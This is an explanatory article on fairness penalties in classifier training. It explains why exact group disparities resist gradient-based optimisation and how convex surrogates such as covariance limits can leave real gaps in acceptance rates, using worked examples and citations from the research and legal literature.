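# Fairness penalties in model training: why exact group disparities are hard to optimise and what surrogate losses enforce instead

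## What is a group fairness penalty and how does it enter training?

A group fairness penalty is a term added to the ordinary loss when training a classifier, a model that sorts people into two classes such as "invite to interview" and "reject". The penalty grows with the gap between two groups' outcomes, such as the difference between the shares of women and men the model accepts. Training minimises the sum of the loss and the penalty, which favours models that predict well and treat the groups more alike. Researchers also call the penalty a fairness regulariser, because regularisation is the general name for adding a term to the loss to favour some models over others.

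Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, group methods for removing discrimination by whether they change the data before training, the learning itself, or the predictions afterwards. A fairness penalty changes the learning. As an example of the discrimination these methods address, the survey describes how St George's Hospital Medical School built an automated screen for applicants from records of its earlier manual screening. The human screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers made more often, so the automated system came to link race and birthplace with a lower chance of acceptance. The bias remained even after non-native applicants' English improved.

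Deleting the group label from the data does not fix this, because a model can pick up the same historical pattern from other features that correlate with the label, as Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fairness Constraints*. A penalty requires the label during training to measure the gap between groups, but the trained model can make decisions without it.

### Scores, thresholds and loss

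Most classifiers compute a real-valued score f(x) from a person's features x and compare it with a threshold. Subtracting the threshold from the score moves the threshold to 0, so the classifier accepts a person if f(x) > 0 and rejects them otherwise. In logistic regression, the score is a weighted sum of the features. The model converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), and a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. The decision depends only on whether the score is above 0, so scores of 0.1 and 9 both lead to acceptance.

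Training means choosing the model's parameters, such as the weights in that sum. For each person i in the training data the developer knows the true outcome y_i, which is +1 or −1, and a loss function ℓ measures how badly the score fits it. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). For someone whose true outcome is +1 it comes to 0.02 at a score of 4, 0.31 at a score of 1 and 4.02 at a score of −4. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all n people:

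(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Gradient descent carries out the search. It computes the gradient, which is the slope of the average loss with respect to every parameter. It then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats.

Gradient descent needs an objective with usable slopes. A function is differentiable if it has a definite slope at every point. It also helps a great deal if the objective is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so descent cannot settle in a worse one. The function t² is both convex and differentiable. The function |t| is convex but has a kink at 0, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1, though a single kink like that usually causes only minor trouble. The logistic loss is convex and differentiable as a function of the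 score. It is also convex in the parameters in logistic regression, but not when a neural network produces the score.

### Measuring the gap

Demographic parity is the requirement that both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. The exact disparity for this criterion, DDP, is the difference between the two rates:

DDP(f) = P(f(x) > 0 | group a) − P(f(x) > 0 | group b)

On a data set each probability is a count, the number of accepted members of the group divided by the size of the group.

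Equality of opportunity restricts the comparison to people with the same true outcome, usually the positive one. For a lender, this means comparing acceptance rates only among people who would in fact repay. Its exact disparity is

DEO(f) = P(f(x) > 0 | y = +1, group a) − P(f(x) > 0 | y = +1, group b)

Ten imaginary applicants make the formulas concrete.

| Group | Scores | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
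|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| b | −1, −1, −1, −1, 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |

The DDP is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The DEO depends on who is qualified, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Suppose the qualified people in group a are three of those with score 1 and the one with −4, and those in group b are the person with score 4 and one of those with −1. The model then accepts three of the four qualified people in group a and one of the two in group b, so the DEO is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, less than half the DDP for the same decisions.

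Someone has to choose the fairness criterion before optimisation starts. Zafar and colleagues suggest basing the choice on where the labels come from. If the training labels record biased past decisions, equal acceptance rates (demographic parity) can offset some of the bias. If the labels record actual outcomes, differences in those outcomes may explain a difference in acceptance rates, and demographic parity can mislead.

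A disparity can also be expressed as a ratio, the smaller rate divided by the larger, with 1 meaning parity. For the ten applicants it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines both the difference and the ratio for both criteria. When few people succeed, a disparity can look small as a difference but large as a ratio. Acceptance rates of 2% and 1% differ by only 0.01, but their ratio is 0.5. Rates of 95% and 80% differ by more, 0.15, but their ratio is closer to parity, at 0.84.

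### The four-fifths rule

US employment law is one reason people care about rates of decisions in particular. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines on hiring tests and other selection procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) write the rule as two inequalities that require each group's acceptance rate to be at least 0.8 times the other's.

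At 0.25, the ten applicants fall far short of the threshold. The guidelines allow for differences that rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant, and this one would probably qualify. If five of the ten were accepted at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. An employer cannot meet the rule by giving the two groups similar average scores, because the rule compares the share of each group that is accepted.

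The rule's legal standing has weakened a good deal since 2025. It serves the doctrine of disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that falls harder on one group, even without intent to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs the EEOC to eliminate such claims from its enforcement work. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), that includes dismissing litigation. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone.

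The guidelines were still in effect on that date. The EEOC plans to rescind them, with a final rule projected for November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The liability itself would remain after rescission because it comes from a statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and the National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it.

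The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. If courts accept this, a US employer that trained a hiring model with a demographic-parity penalty on race might face a discrimination claim because of the penalty.

### Penalty and constraint

With a loss and a disparity in hand, a developer can combine them in two ways. The penalised form adds them up, with a weight λ ≥ 0 on the disparity:

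minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + λ · |DDP(f)|

The constrained form keeps the loss as the only thing to minimise and puts a limit ε on the disparity:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) subject to |DDP(f)| ≤ ε

The weight λ sets how much extra loss is acceptable for a given reduction in disparity. At λ = 0.5, cutting the disparity by 0.2 justifies an increase of up to 0.1 in average loss, and at λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. The limit ε is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the disparity. For example, ε = 0.1 lets the acceptance rates differ by up to ten percentage points. A developer can take ε from a policy, but has to find a suitable λ by training the model repeatedly. Khatti and colleagues give the burden of that tuning as one of their main reasons for preferring hard constraints.

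Setting ε to exactly 0 is rarely sensible. For example, if one group has five people and another has seven, their acceptance rates can be equal only at 0 or 1.

The two forms are closely related. Zafar and colleagues note that one can move a constraint into the objective, where its Lagrange multiplier (the rate at which the lowest achievable loss rises as the limit tightens) serves as λ. In a convex problem, under mild conditions, every limit ε has a matching weight λ. Without convexity, a matching weight may not exist. Suppose only three models are available, with disparities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and average losses of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.20. A developer who sets ε = 0.4 gets the second model. No value of λ selects that model, because the first has the lowest total when λ is below 1/6 and the third has the lowest total when λ is above 1/6. As λ increases, the disparity stays at 0.6 and then drops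 straight to 0.

Zafar and colleagues also reverse the constrained problem, minimising a proxy for the disparity while keeping the loss to at most 1 + γ times an unconstrained model's loss. They had in mind employers who can justify some disparity by business necessity but must keep it as small as their performance requirements allow.

### Signed, absolute and squared penalties

Using the absolute value in these formulas is a choice that affects how the penalty behaves. In the ten-applicant example, rejecting one more member of group a lowers the DDP by 0.2. The table shows the three usual penalties, before multiplication by λ, as a developer changes acceptances in group a to rejections one at a time.

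| DDP | Signed difference | Absolute value | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The signed difference keeps falling after the groups have reached parity. Its lowest possible value is −1, for a model that rejects all of group a and accepts all of group b. With five people per group, the term λ · DDP adds λ/5 to the training objective for every acceptance in group a and subtracts λ/5 for every acceptance in group b, even after parity. Whether the result is fair therefore depends entirely on λ. The signed form is much easier to analyse, though, because it splits into a separate contribution from each person. Song and colleagues build their theory on an objective of this kind and leave λ to the decision maker.

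Absolute and squared penalties are both smallest at parity, but the absolute penalty falls at a constant rate as the disparity shrinks, while the squared penalty falls more and more slowly. Reducing the disparity from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers either penalty by 0.2λ. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0 lowers the absolute penalty by another 0.2λ, but the squared penalty by only 0.04λ. If that last reduction raises average loss by 0.1, it improves the overall training objective once λ exceeds 0.5 with the absolute penalty, but only once λ exceeds 2.5 with the squared penalty. Squared penalties therefore tend to leave a small disparity, though they are convenient for gradient descent because they have no kink at zero. Because the two penalties scale differently, a value of λ from one experiment means little in another that used a different form.

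### The first fairness regularisers

The idea goes back to work published in 2011 and 2012, in which Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues added a term to the objective of logistic regression that penalised discrimination. Zafar and colleagues, who regarded this as the closest forerunner of their own method, note that it applied only to logistic regression, handled only a single two-valued attribute, and did not keep that attribute out of the decisions.

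Yahav Bechavod and Katrina Ligett followed in 2017 with a penalty method. Song and colleagues cite it as an example of the now common approach of adding a weighted measure of unfairness to the prediction loss. They also cite it for replacing that measure with a surrogate, a better-behaved function of the score. Gradient descent needs some such replacement because the exact disparity is based on counts of decisions, so it changes only in jumps.

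## Why can the exact disparity not be minimised directly?

Gradient descent fails on the exact disparity because the disparity is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show how to change the model's parameters. The disparity is also non-convex, so even with a useful gradient, the search could end at a poor model.

The ten applicants from the previous section illustrate both. Suppose a developer can change only one parameter, a shift t that the model adds to every score. The model then accepts a person if f(x) + t > 0. In group a, it accepts the four people with score 1 once t exceeds −1, and the one with score −4 once t exceeds 4. In group b, it accepts the person with score 4 once t exceeds −4, and the four with score −1 once t exceeds 1.

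| Shift t | Accepted in a | Accepted in b | DDP | Absolute disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t ≤ −4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 < t ≤ −1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| −1 < t ≤ 1 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 < t ≤ 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| t > 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

### Zero gradients

The absolute disparity is 0.6 at t = 0 and is still 0.6 at t = −0.1 and t = 0.1, so its slope at t = 0 is zero. The slope is also zero at every other shift except −4, −1, 1 and 4, where the disparity jumps and the slope is undefined.

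Increasing the weight λ does not help, because it only multiplies a gradient that is already zero. With λ = 1,000, the penalty at t = 0 is 600, but its gradient is still zero. Gradient descent therefore takes the same steps as it would without the penalty and produces the same model.

The same is true of models with many parameters. In a linear classifier, the decision about a person changes only when the weights cross the boundary where that person's score is exactly 0. These boundaries divide the space of possible weights into regions, and within each region every decision stays the same, so the disparity does too. A neural network's scores also change continuously with its parameters, so a small enough change moves nobody across the threshold.

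The flatness comes from having a finite number of people. Suppose instead that the scores followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.5 for group a and −0.5 for group b. The DDP would be 0.38 at t = 0 and would change smoothly with t. Its slope would be the density of group a's scores at the threshold minus the density of group b's. A count of accepted people contains no information about those densities, because it leaves out how close anyone is to the threshold.

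### Non-convexity

The absolute disparity of the ten applicants is 0 at t = −5 and at t = 5, but 0.6 at t = 0. A convex function could not rise above 0 between those two points, so the absolute disparity is not convex. Taking the absolute value is not the cause, because the signed DDP is not convex either. It is −0.2 at t = −2 and at t = 2, but 0.6 in between.

No choice of features or data can make the exact disparity of a linear classifier convex, unless that disparity is constant. If a convex function rises anywhere, it keeps rising at least as steeply in that direction and eventually exceeds any limit. A disparity can't do that, because it always lies between −1 and 1. More data would not help. In the bell-curve example the DDP is smooth, but it still rises to a peak of 0.38 at t = 0 and falls towards 0 on both sides.

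*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) names non-convexity as the main issue in training under a limit on the exact DDP. The paper maps the DDP of linear classifiers with two features over a range of slopes and intercepts, and marks the area where the classifier gives everyone the same prediction. These constant classifiers, which accept or reject everyone, always have a disparity of 0. For the ten applicants, no other shift does. When a developer can change more than a single shift, useful models with zero disparity may also exist, but the useless constant ones remain.

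### What smoothing changes

The step from rejection to acceptance can be replaced with a smooth curve, such as the logistic function applied to the score minus the threshold. People close to the threshold then contribute to the gradient, while those far from it contribute almost nothing. In effect, the smooth curve estimates the density of scores around the threshold, which the count does not provide.

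For the ten applicants, the absolute difference between the groups' averages on this curve is 0.18 at t = 0. It falls to 0 near t = 2, rises to 0.07 around t = 3.5, and then approaches 0 as t grows. Gradient descent now has a nonzero slope to follow almost everywhere, but its result depends on the starting point. If it starts at t = 1, it settles near t = 2, where the exact disparity is still 0.2. Starting at t = 5, it keeps increasing t, and the model accepts everyone.

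Smoothing removes the flatness but not the non-convexity, because the argument about limits applies to any curve that stays between 0 and 1. Khatti and colleagues accept this and build their method on a smooth, bounded, non-convex replacement for the step. How much the non-convexity matters seems to depend on the problem. In *Solving Constrained Affine Heaviside Composite Optimization Problems by a Progressive IP Approach*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) study objectives and constraints that contain step functions. They judge that smoothing works "arguably well" for choosing treatments without constraints, but that it easily gets stuck at inferior solutions when the constraints themselves contain steps.

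### Computational hardness

Where gradient descent fails, other algorithms can still solve the exact problem if there are few parameters. With one shift to choose, an algorithm can sort the ten scores and try one shift from each of the five intervals. But the number of regions to try grows quickly with the number of parameters. A linear classifier with two features can divide 1,000 people into accepted and rejected in at most 999,002 ways, which a computer can check one by one. With ten features, the maximum is about 5 × 10²³.

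*Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) gives results of this kind for a related task, choosing the weights of a score so that the k highest-scoring candidates include a required share of each protected group. In the paper's example, a college admissions officer weights grades and test scores equally, and the top 500 applicants include 150 women and 30 Black students. The officer's targets are 200 and 50, so the officer looks for weights close to the original ones that meet both targets.

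With one protected group and a fixed number of attributes, an algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of candidates. If the number of attributes can grow, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many other problems that have none known. With many protected groups, it is NP-hard even for two attributes, because candidates can have tied scores and the algorithm must break the ties in a way that suits every group.

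This task is harder than penalised training in one respect. A classifier can always reach demographic parity by rejecting everyone, so the difficulty lies in finding a fair classifier that is also accurate. An admissions officer with 500 places to fill can't reject everyone, so even finding a fair selection may be difficult.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, proved a hardness result for classification itself under equalized odds. This criterion is stricter than equality of opportunity because it requires equal acceptance rates between groups among people whose true outcome is negative, as well as among those whose true outcome is positive. The result uses the convex hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). The benchmark is the lowest hinge loss of any linear classifier whose decisions meet the criterion exactly. An algorithm succeeds if it finds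 any classifier, linear or not, whose loss is less than 1/8 above the benchmark and whose acceptance rates, for each true outcome, differ between groups by less than 1/8.

If a conjecture from complexity theory holds, no algorithm can efficiently fit a linear classifier with the hinge loss under a fairness condition on its exact decisions for every possible data distribution. The conjecture is that computers cannot efficiently tell random systems of parity constraints from systems in which some assignment satisfies almost every constraint. Woodworth and colleagues say the task takes exponential time, but their proof shows only that the time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features. Without the fairness condition, the problem is convex and computers solve it routinely, so the difficulty comes from the condition on exact decisions.

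The proof starts from a result by Amit Daniely, who showed, under the same conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can reliably do better than guessing on some data sets, even when a linear classifier with a low error rate exists. Woodworth and colleagues make such a data set the minority group, one sixteenth of the population. They make the majority group easy to classify, with only two kinds of people, and set the proportions of its outcomes so that the natural classifier has the same error rates there as the best linear classifier has on the minority.

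A low overall loss then requires good decisions for the majority, and equal rates extend that accuracy to the minority. If the best linear classifier misclassifies less than a tenth of the minority, the algorithm's classifier misclassifies at most about 46% of it. Daniely's result rules out even this error rate, which is only slightly better than guessing.

The theorem concerns the worst case and its proof uses artificial data, so it does not show that a particular lending or hiring data set is hard. It also does not carry over directly to demographic parity or equality of opportunity, the two criteria used here, because a model could satisfy either one by accepting the right share of the minority at random, without having to classify its members correctly. Random acceptance fails equalized odds because it gives qualified and unqualified people the same chance of being accepted.

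### Mixed-integer programming

Some researchers optimise the exact measure anyway, without gradients. Mixed-integer programming is a set of methods for problems in which some variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers. For a fair classifier, the model's weights are the ordinary variables. Each person i also gets a binary variable z_i, which is 1 if the model accepts them and 0 if it rejects them. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, set out the formulation. With two groups, the limit on the disparity becomes

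|average of z_i over group a − average of z_i over group b| ≤ ε

This is the exact disparity, yet it is a simple linear condition on the variables z_i. The non-convexity has moved elsewhere, into the requirement that each z_i be 0 or 1 and agree with the person's score. Two inequalities enforce the agreement, with M a constant at least as large as any score the model might need:

f(x_i) ≥ −M·(1 − z_i) and f(x_i) ≤ M·z_i

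If z_i is 1, the left inequality requires a score of at least 0 and the right one has no effect. If z_i is 0, the right inequality requires a score of at most 0 and the left one has no effect.

Some fairness criteria do not become linear in this way. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, wanted to include measures such as the false discovery rate, the share of accepted people whose true outcome is negative. The model's decisions affect both the numerator and the denominator of this rate, so limits on its ratio between groups are generally non-convex, even if the classifier can be any function. The paper replaced the limit on the ratio with fixed lower and upper limits on each group's rate. For example, keeping every group's rate between 0.08 and 0.10 guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8.

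A solver usually begins by letting each z_i take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easier to solve, and its minimum is a lower bound on the loss of any solution with binary z_i. The solver then splits the problem into cases, such as z_1 = 0 and z_1 = 1, computes a bound for each, and discards every case whose bound is higher than the loss of the best binary solution found so far. Once no cases remain, the best solution found is provably optimal.

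The method is fast only if the bounds are tight, and here they tend to be very loose. With M = 100 and the original scores of the ten applicants, the inequalities allow any z between 0.01 and 1 for a person with score 1, and any z between 0 and 0.96 for the person with score −4. Setting all ten variables to 0.5 satisfies every inequality and makes the two averages equal, although the actual acceptance rates differ by 0.6. The fairness limit therefore has no effect in the relaxed problem, and the solver has to enforce it case by case.

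Justin and colleagues say that fair models of this kind are hard to solve to optimality partly because of this looseness and partly because the disparity limit links the variables of everyone in the data. They call the need for at least one binary variable per person a major bottleneck. Decision trees can be an exception, because exact methods for training them often already contain the necessary variables. Justin and colleagues report that, on data sets small enough to solve, exact methods gave significantly fairer models than simpler heuristics without losing accuracy.

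In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues trained linear classifiers on samples of 10,000 people from five sets of Californian census data. They used Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on 16 processor cores, with a limit of four hours per model. Their criterion compares false positive rates rather than acceptance rates, and it covers subgroups defined by every combination of protected attributes, such as white women over 60. It multiplies each subgroup's gap by the share of all people who belong to that subgroup and have negative outcomes. If that share is a tenth, a limit of 0.01 allows a gap of ten percentage points.

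One of the data sets had 56 million such subgroups. The solver added a constraint only when a candidate model violated the limit for some subgroup, and it never needed more than 47 constraints. The trained models kept to the limit almost exactly on the training data. On new data they exceeded it slightly, mostly by less than half, and they lost little accuracy. This is good evidence that exact methods can enforce a hard limit on problems of moderate size, but 10,000 people and a linear model are modest by machine learning standards. Němeček and colleagues recommend the approach for interpretable models with few parameters. They also cite an estimate that solvers become about 22% more efficient each year, apart from gains in hardware, which would double their speed every three and a half years.

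Training with convex constraints is much faster. In an experiment in *Randomized Feasibility Methods for Constrained Optimization with Adaptive Step Sizes* (2026), four algorithms took between 8 and 77 seconds to fit a logistic regression to 10,000 generated samples with 500 features and 1,000 convex fairness constraints. The problem and hardware differ from those of Němeček and colleagues, so the comparison with their four hours is rough. Song and colleagues say surrogate methods dominate this field because they can handle large data sets.

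Zheng and colleagues try to narrow the gap by solving a series of smaller integer programs instead of one that contains every binary variable. They prove only that the method converges to a local optimum. In their tests, it found good solutions to large problems for which a global solver ran out of time before finding any solution that satisfied the constraints. Those tests placed a constraint on precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, rather than on a group disparity.

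### Comparison with ordinary classification

The 0–1 loss in ordinary classification, which counts wrong decisions, is also flat almost everywhere and non-convex, and Daniely's result shows that minimising it can be hard even for linear classifiers. In practice this is rarely a problem, because convex losses are good replacements for it. The logistic loss of a wrong decision is always at least log 2, or about 0.69, so an average logistic loss of 0.069 guarantees an error rate of at most 10%. Statisticians also know which convex losses lead to the same decisions as the 0–1 loss when data are unlimited and the model is unrestricted.

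The guarantee works because errors all count in the same direction, so training only has to lower an upper bound. If a convex function g lies above the step everywhere, its average over a group is at least as high as the group's acceptance rate. But the difference between two groups' averages can be above or below the true difference in their rates, so it is no longer a bound. It may not be convex either. With g(s) = max(0, 1 + s), the surrogate disparity of the ten applicants is −0.6 at t = −2, 0.6 at t = 0 and 0 at t = 3, and a convex function cannot rise and then fall.

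Rewriting the disparity solves half of the problem. A group's acceptance rate is 1 minus its rejection rate, so

DDP(f) = P(f(x) > 0 | group a) + P(f(x) ≤ 0 | group b) − 1

For the ten applicants this is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Both rates now have a plus sign, so replacing each step with a convex function that lies above it gives a convex upper bound on the DDP. In this form, lowering the signed disparity is no harder than ordinary classification with group membership as the label. Song and colleagues use a similar link to write the exact objective as one 0–1 risk minus λ times another. The subtracted risk is how often the decisions would be wrong if used to guess group membership, so minimising the objective favours models whose decisions reveal little about the group.

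However, an upper bound on the DDP only stops the model from favouring group a. Parity also needs a lower bound, to stop it from favouring group b. Setting a lower bound on a convex surrogate means setting an upper bound on its negative, which is concave. Lohaus and colleagues point out that taking the absolute value of a convex surrogate therefore produces a convex-concave problem. Such problems are difficult to optimise, with no guarantee of finding a global optimum.

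Steps with opposite signs can also mean that no best model exists, a problem unrelated to gradients. Suppose the loss for the ten applicants is lowest at t = 0.5 and rises equally on either side, and the limit on the absolute disparity is 0.2. This allows shifts up to −1 and above 1. A shift of 1.01 is better than 1.1, and 1.001 is better still, but at exactly 1 the disparity is 0.6, so no allowed shift is best. When only errors count, a developer can avoid this by treating a score exactly at the threshold as correct. With two groups, a convention that suits one sign is wrong for the other. Zheng and colleagues found that choosing conventions for mathematical convenience made their models less faithful to the intended goal. They instead move the threshold by a small margin ε in the terms with a minus sign.

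The upper and lower bounds do not conflict if g is a straight line, because a straight line is both convex and concave. With g(s) = s, a linear classifier's surrogate disparity and the negative of that disparity are both convex in the weights, so the absolute value of the disparity is convex too.

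## What do convex surrogates replace, and what do they miss?

The simplest convex surrogate is the straight line g(r) = r, which uses each person's score r in place of the yes-or-no decision. The surrogate disparity is then the difference between the groups' average scores. Training a linear classifier under a limit on this difference is fast and reliable, but two groups with the same average score can have very different acceptance rates.

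### The linear surrogate and the covariance

Write m_a and m_b for the average scores of the two groups, so that the linear surrogate disparity is m_a − m_b. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the features plus an intercept, f(x) = w·x + c. The intercept is the same for everyone and cancels, which leaves

m_a − m_b = w · (average features of group a − average features of group b)

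The part in brackets is a fixed list of numbers that the developer can compute before training. The limit |m_a − m_b| ≤ ε is therefore two linear inequalities in the weights, which any convex solver can handle.

Zafar and colleagues reached the same quantity by another route. They limit the covariance between group membership and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, which they take to be the score in a linear model. Let s_i be 1 for members of group a and 0 for members of group b, with average s̄ = n_a/n, where n_a and n_b are the sizes of the groups. The covariance is

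(1/n) Σ (s_i − s̄) · f(x_i)

The factor s_i − s̄ equals n_b/n for everyone in group a and −n_a/n for everyone in group b. The scores in group a add up to n_a·m_a and those in group b to n_b·m_b, so

covariance = (n_a·n_b/n²) · (m_a − m_b)

Khatti and colleagues state this identity as a theorem. The factor is 1/4 when the groups are the same size, but only 0.0475 when one group makes up 5% of the data. A covariance limit of 0.01 lets the average scores differ by up to 0.04 with equal groups and by up to 0.21 with the 5% group. The same limit is therefore much looser when one group is a small minority.

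*Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) uses the difference in average scores directly. Its criterion is equality of opportunity, so it averages only over people whose true outcome is positive. Lohaus and colleagues note that for this criterion the two methods differ only in the constant that multiplies each score.

The effect of any limit above 0 also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing the weights and the intercept by 10 divides m_a − m_b by 10 without changing any decisions. So ε = 0.1 no longer means ten percentage points, as it did for the exact disparity, and a developer has to find a suitable value by trial.

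### What convexity buys

When the loss and the constraint are both convex, training can reach a global minimum from any starting point. Zafar and colleagues point out that the resulting trade-off is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other weights give both a lower loss and a smaller covariance.

Solvers can also measure how close they are to the best solution. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) presents an algorithm for constrained convex problems that computes a certificate as it runs. The certificate bounds how far the current model violates the constraints. Combined with a measure of how steeply the objective rises away from its minimum, it also bounds how far the loss is above the lowest achievable value.

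Lin and Zhang run one test on COMPAS, a data set of criminal records and demographic details published by ProPublica. The fairness condition requires each group's average "clipped score" to be at least 0.9 times the other's. The clipped score is 0.5 + r, limited to the range 0 to 1. This clipping makes the condition non-convex, so Lin and Zhang rearrange the condition to give every term a plus sign, then replace the clipped score with a convex function, either log(1 + e^r)/log 4 or max(0, 0.5 + r). With both functions, the algorithm came within 0.000001 of the lowest achievable loss and exceeded the limits by no more than that. The models had 37 features, and the loss covered 4,115 people.

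This precision applies to the surrogate problem. The experiment's reported results do not include acceptance rates, which could differ greatly between groups even if the surrogate problem were solved perfectly. Suppose a model gives everyone in one group a score of 0.02 and everyone in the other a score of −0.02. The average clipped scores are 0.52 and 0.48, a ratio of 0.92, so the model meets the original condition and both convex versions. But it accepts everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

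Convexity also helps in statistics. *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence intervals for the weights of a classifier that learns from one person at a time. Its penalty is the squared covariance between group membership and score, summed over any number of groups. A confidence interval needs a single set of best weights to estimate, and adding a convex penalty to a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards at least as much as some parabola) guarantees that there is only one.

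Shi and colleagues write that "equal mean scores do not imply equal threshold decision rates" and that a smaller penalty does not guarantee a smaller gap in decisions. In their classification example, they compute that gap separately from the thresholded decisions. But if the model predicts a number, such as a wage, and the goal is equal average predictions across groups, the linear formula measures the disparity itself.

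### Equal averages, unequal decisions

The linear surrogate disparity can be 0 even when acceptance rates differ widely, as the ten applicants show. Group a's scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, and group b's are −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4. The acceptance rates are 0.8 and 0.2, but one extreme score in each group cancels the other four, so both groups average 0 and the surrogate disparity is 0. A penalty on the surrogate would already be at its minimum and would not change the model.

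The surrogate disparity can also have the wrong sign. Among the qualified applicants, group a's scores are 1, 1, 1 and −4, and group b's are 4 and −1. The averages are −0.25 and 1.5, so the surrogate disparity is −1.75, which suggests that the model favours group b. But the model accepts three quarters of the qualified applicants in group a and only half of those in group b. Moving the surrogate disparity towards zero means raising group a's scores relative to group b's, which may widen the real gap.

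Errors occur in the other direction too. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2018) constructed two small data sets in *Fairness-aware Classification*. In the first, the linear surrogate disparity is 0 but the acceptance rates differ by 0.25. In the second, the acceptance rates are equal but the surrogate disparity is 0.5, so a strict limit on the surrogate would rule out a fair classifier.

This second data set conflicts with a remark by Zafar and colleagues, who say that equal acceptance rates make the covariance approximately zero if the training set is large enough. If 80% of each group score 1, and the rest score −4 in group a and −9 in group b, the acceptance rates are equal but the average scores are 0 and −1, however many people there are.

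The linear surrogate works well when the two groups' scores have the same distribution apart from a shift. Equal averages then make the distributions identical, so the acceptance rates agree at any threshold. This condition may be roughly true of a simple model that adds up many features, but it fails if one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in group a and 2 in group b. The model accepts scores above 0, which is half of each group. If an employer with fewer vacancies lowers every score by 2, the model accepts 2.3% of group a and 15.9% of group b. The ratio of the rates falls from 1 to 0.14, far below four-fifths, while the linear surrogate disparity stays at 0.

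Lowering every score by the same amount changes only the intercept, and Lohaus and colleagues prove that the linear surrogate does not depend on the intercept. They trained a linear classifier under the linear constraint on data with two features, and sliding its decision boundary sideways changed the exact disparity but not the surrogate. The same is true of the ten applicants. When a shift t is added to every score, the absolute disparity is 0, 0.2 or 0.6 depending on t, while the linear surrogate disparity stays at 0. The surrogate therefore has no direct effect on the intercept chosen in training, even though the intercept largely determines how many people the model accepts in each group.

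### Flexible models

The linear surrogate has even less effect on models that can adjust the scores of particular people. Lohaus and colleagues tested this on Adult, a data set of census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained classifiers on 1,000 people and measured the DDP on another 1,000. Each classifier scores a person by their similarity to a set of reference people, with one weight per reference person. It measures similarity with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which decreases with distance and allows very irregular decision boundaries.

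The researchers varied the fairness limit ε and, separately, the strength of an ordinary regularisation term that keeps the weights small and the model simple. Regularisation affected these models' fairness more than ε did. Tightening ε reduced the DDP when regularisation was stronger, but had no visible effect when it was weak.

They attribute this to a complex model's ability to change a few scores a lot. In a group of 500 people, for example, lowering ten scores by 25 each reduces the average by 0.5. If the model was already rejecting those ten people, none of its decisions change. Counting weights leads to the same conclusion. With ε = 0, the constraint is a single linear equation, which removes one degree of freedom. That is a large loss for a model with two or three weights but a very small one for a model with hundreds.

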